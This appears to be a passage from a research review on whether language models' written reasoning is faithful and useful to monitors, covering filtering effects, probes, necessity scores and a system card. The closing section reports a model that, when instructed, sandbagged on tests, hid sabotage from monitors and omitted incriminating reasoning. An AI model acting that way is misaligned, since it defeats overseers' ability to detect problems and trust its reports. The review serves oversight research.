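Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often unsound reasoning passes such a filter. They trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. On problems as hard as those in training, correct answers and valid reasoning nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, the main model answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid cases had correct arithmetic and format but used the wrong quantities, so a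 quick reader might miss the fault.

These figures imply that correct answers with valid reasoning made up about 40% of all cases. If valid reasoning almost always led to a correct answer, about 60% of all the reasoning was invalid, and the filter cut that share roughly in half. About 30% of the invalid reasoning would then have ended in a correct answer. Simple luck may not account for all of these correct answers, since always answering zero would succeed only about 15% of the time on these problems. Some errors may have been harmless, such as using a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value. The models may also have done useful work that the text did not record.

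Another experiment supports the last possibility. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on correct answers paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. The model never produced valid reasoning, but it correctly answered 82% of problems of a difficulty it had seen in training, mostly the short ones. On harder problems, it did no better than always answering zero.

Pan and Pan's test of edited reasoning comes closer to measuring the collider itself. The effect of looking only at correct answers follows an exact formula, in which A is 1 if a model's answer changes properly after an edit and C is 1 if its original answer was correct:

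rate among correct answers − rate among all answers = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance measures how far A and C go together, whatever the reason. Pan and Pan also calculated the difference that would arise if a model reached correct answers either by following its reasoning faithfully or by taking a shortcut. This strict version of the collider predicted differences of 11.7 to 56.3 percentage points for the four models, far above the 1.6 to 7.4 they measured. For one model it required a negative share of shortcuts, which is impossible. It is therefore wrong for these models. A weaker version could still contribute, because their detector would miss a shortcut that led to the correct answer if the reasoning did not acknowledge it. No experiment seems to have measured soundness and luck separately and shown how filtering changes the association between them.

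The filter can also change which problems remain. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares 1,000 pieces of reasoning with the 421 of them that reached correct answers. The standard deviation of their length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300, because the filter mostly removed long explorations of difficult problems. Models trained on the full set adjusted the length of their reasoning to a problem's difficulty, but models trained on the filtered set largely did not. The smaller number of examples may explain some of this difference.

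### When the reasoning does the work

Written reasoning can help a model reach its answer, as it did on the logic problems that Cox and colleagues used. It raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Before the model reasoned, probes predicted its answers less well on these problems than on the other tasks.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At different points in the reasoning, they used probes to predict the final answer, interrupted the models to make them answer, and had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for a conclusion in the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level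 science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measure the contrast as the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improve. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so GPT-OSS's reasoning followed its internal progress less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did, even on the harder science questions. The final answer became predictable later in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the same question may require reasoning from one model and not from another.

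They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in its answer but the text doesn't show it. This is a form of omission but not necessarily rationalization, because the model may use the remaining text to check its likely answer. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large changes in confidence, which suggests they usually reflect real uncertainty.

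To find out whether a particular answer needed its reasoning, an overseer can remove the reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned this into a score. If p is the probability of the model's answer with its reasoning and q the probability without it, then

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A value near 0 means that the reasoning was unnecessary, and a value near 1 means that the answer depended on it. A second score measures whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is paraphrased, which would disrupt a hidden code like the encoding in feature selectors. A third measures whether irrelevant text of the same length works equally well. To check the scores, the researchers trained models to have each fault, using tasks that another model mostly failed without reasoning. They report that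 the scores could distinguish the faults.

The necessity score can be misleading when a model is nearly certain of its answer. If reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 0.10 to 0.90, the score is 0.91. If it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the score is still 0.83, although the model would almost always have given the same answer without the reasoning. An overseer should look at the two probabilities as well as the score.

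### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Even reasoning that determines the answer may not help an overseer. Li and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which means that the text reflects the computation behind the answer, from monitorability, which means that a particular monitor can detect a particular problem from the information it has. They argue that each property needs its own evidence and support this with two studies of open models.

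The study of security flaws found a direction in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that indicated whether its reasoning identified a flaw. Removing this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the direction influences the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades were right 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted a claim that certain characters would cause a memory overflow, although the functions involved all stop at those characters.

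In the other study, a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option swayed the model on 112 of 398 questions. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases as swayed or not, but seven attempts to locate the cause inside the model failed. A rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor didn't need the reasoning. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of a selected set of cases, but a mention doesn't prove that the text describes the expert's influence accurately.

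Both studies are small, and neither establishes whether the reasoning was faithful. A stronger jury might have done better. The argument doesn't depend on these results, because a monitor can find a faithful text too difficult to judge or succeed without using the text. An overseer who wants to rely on written reasoning has to test it with the monitor and the kind of problem they intend to use.

### A current frontier model

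OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline was significant across most output lengths. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage from the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text.

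These findings show that a current model can omit relevant facts from its reasoning, mostly when told to, but not that it chooses reasons to fit an answer it has already reached. In its other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But if a monitor finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning, that is less reassuring than the same result for Sol, because Astra is better at leaving such things out. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.
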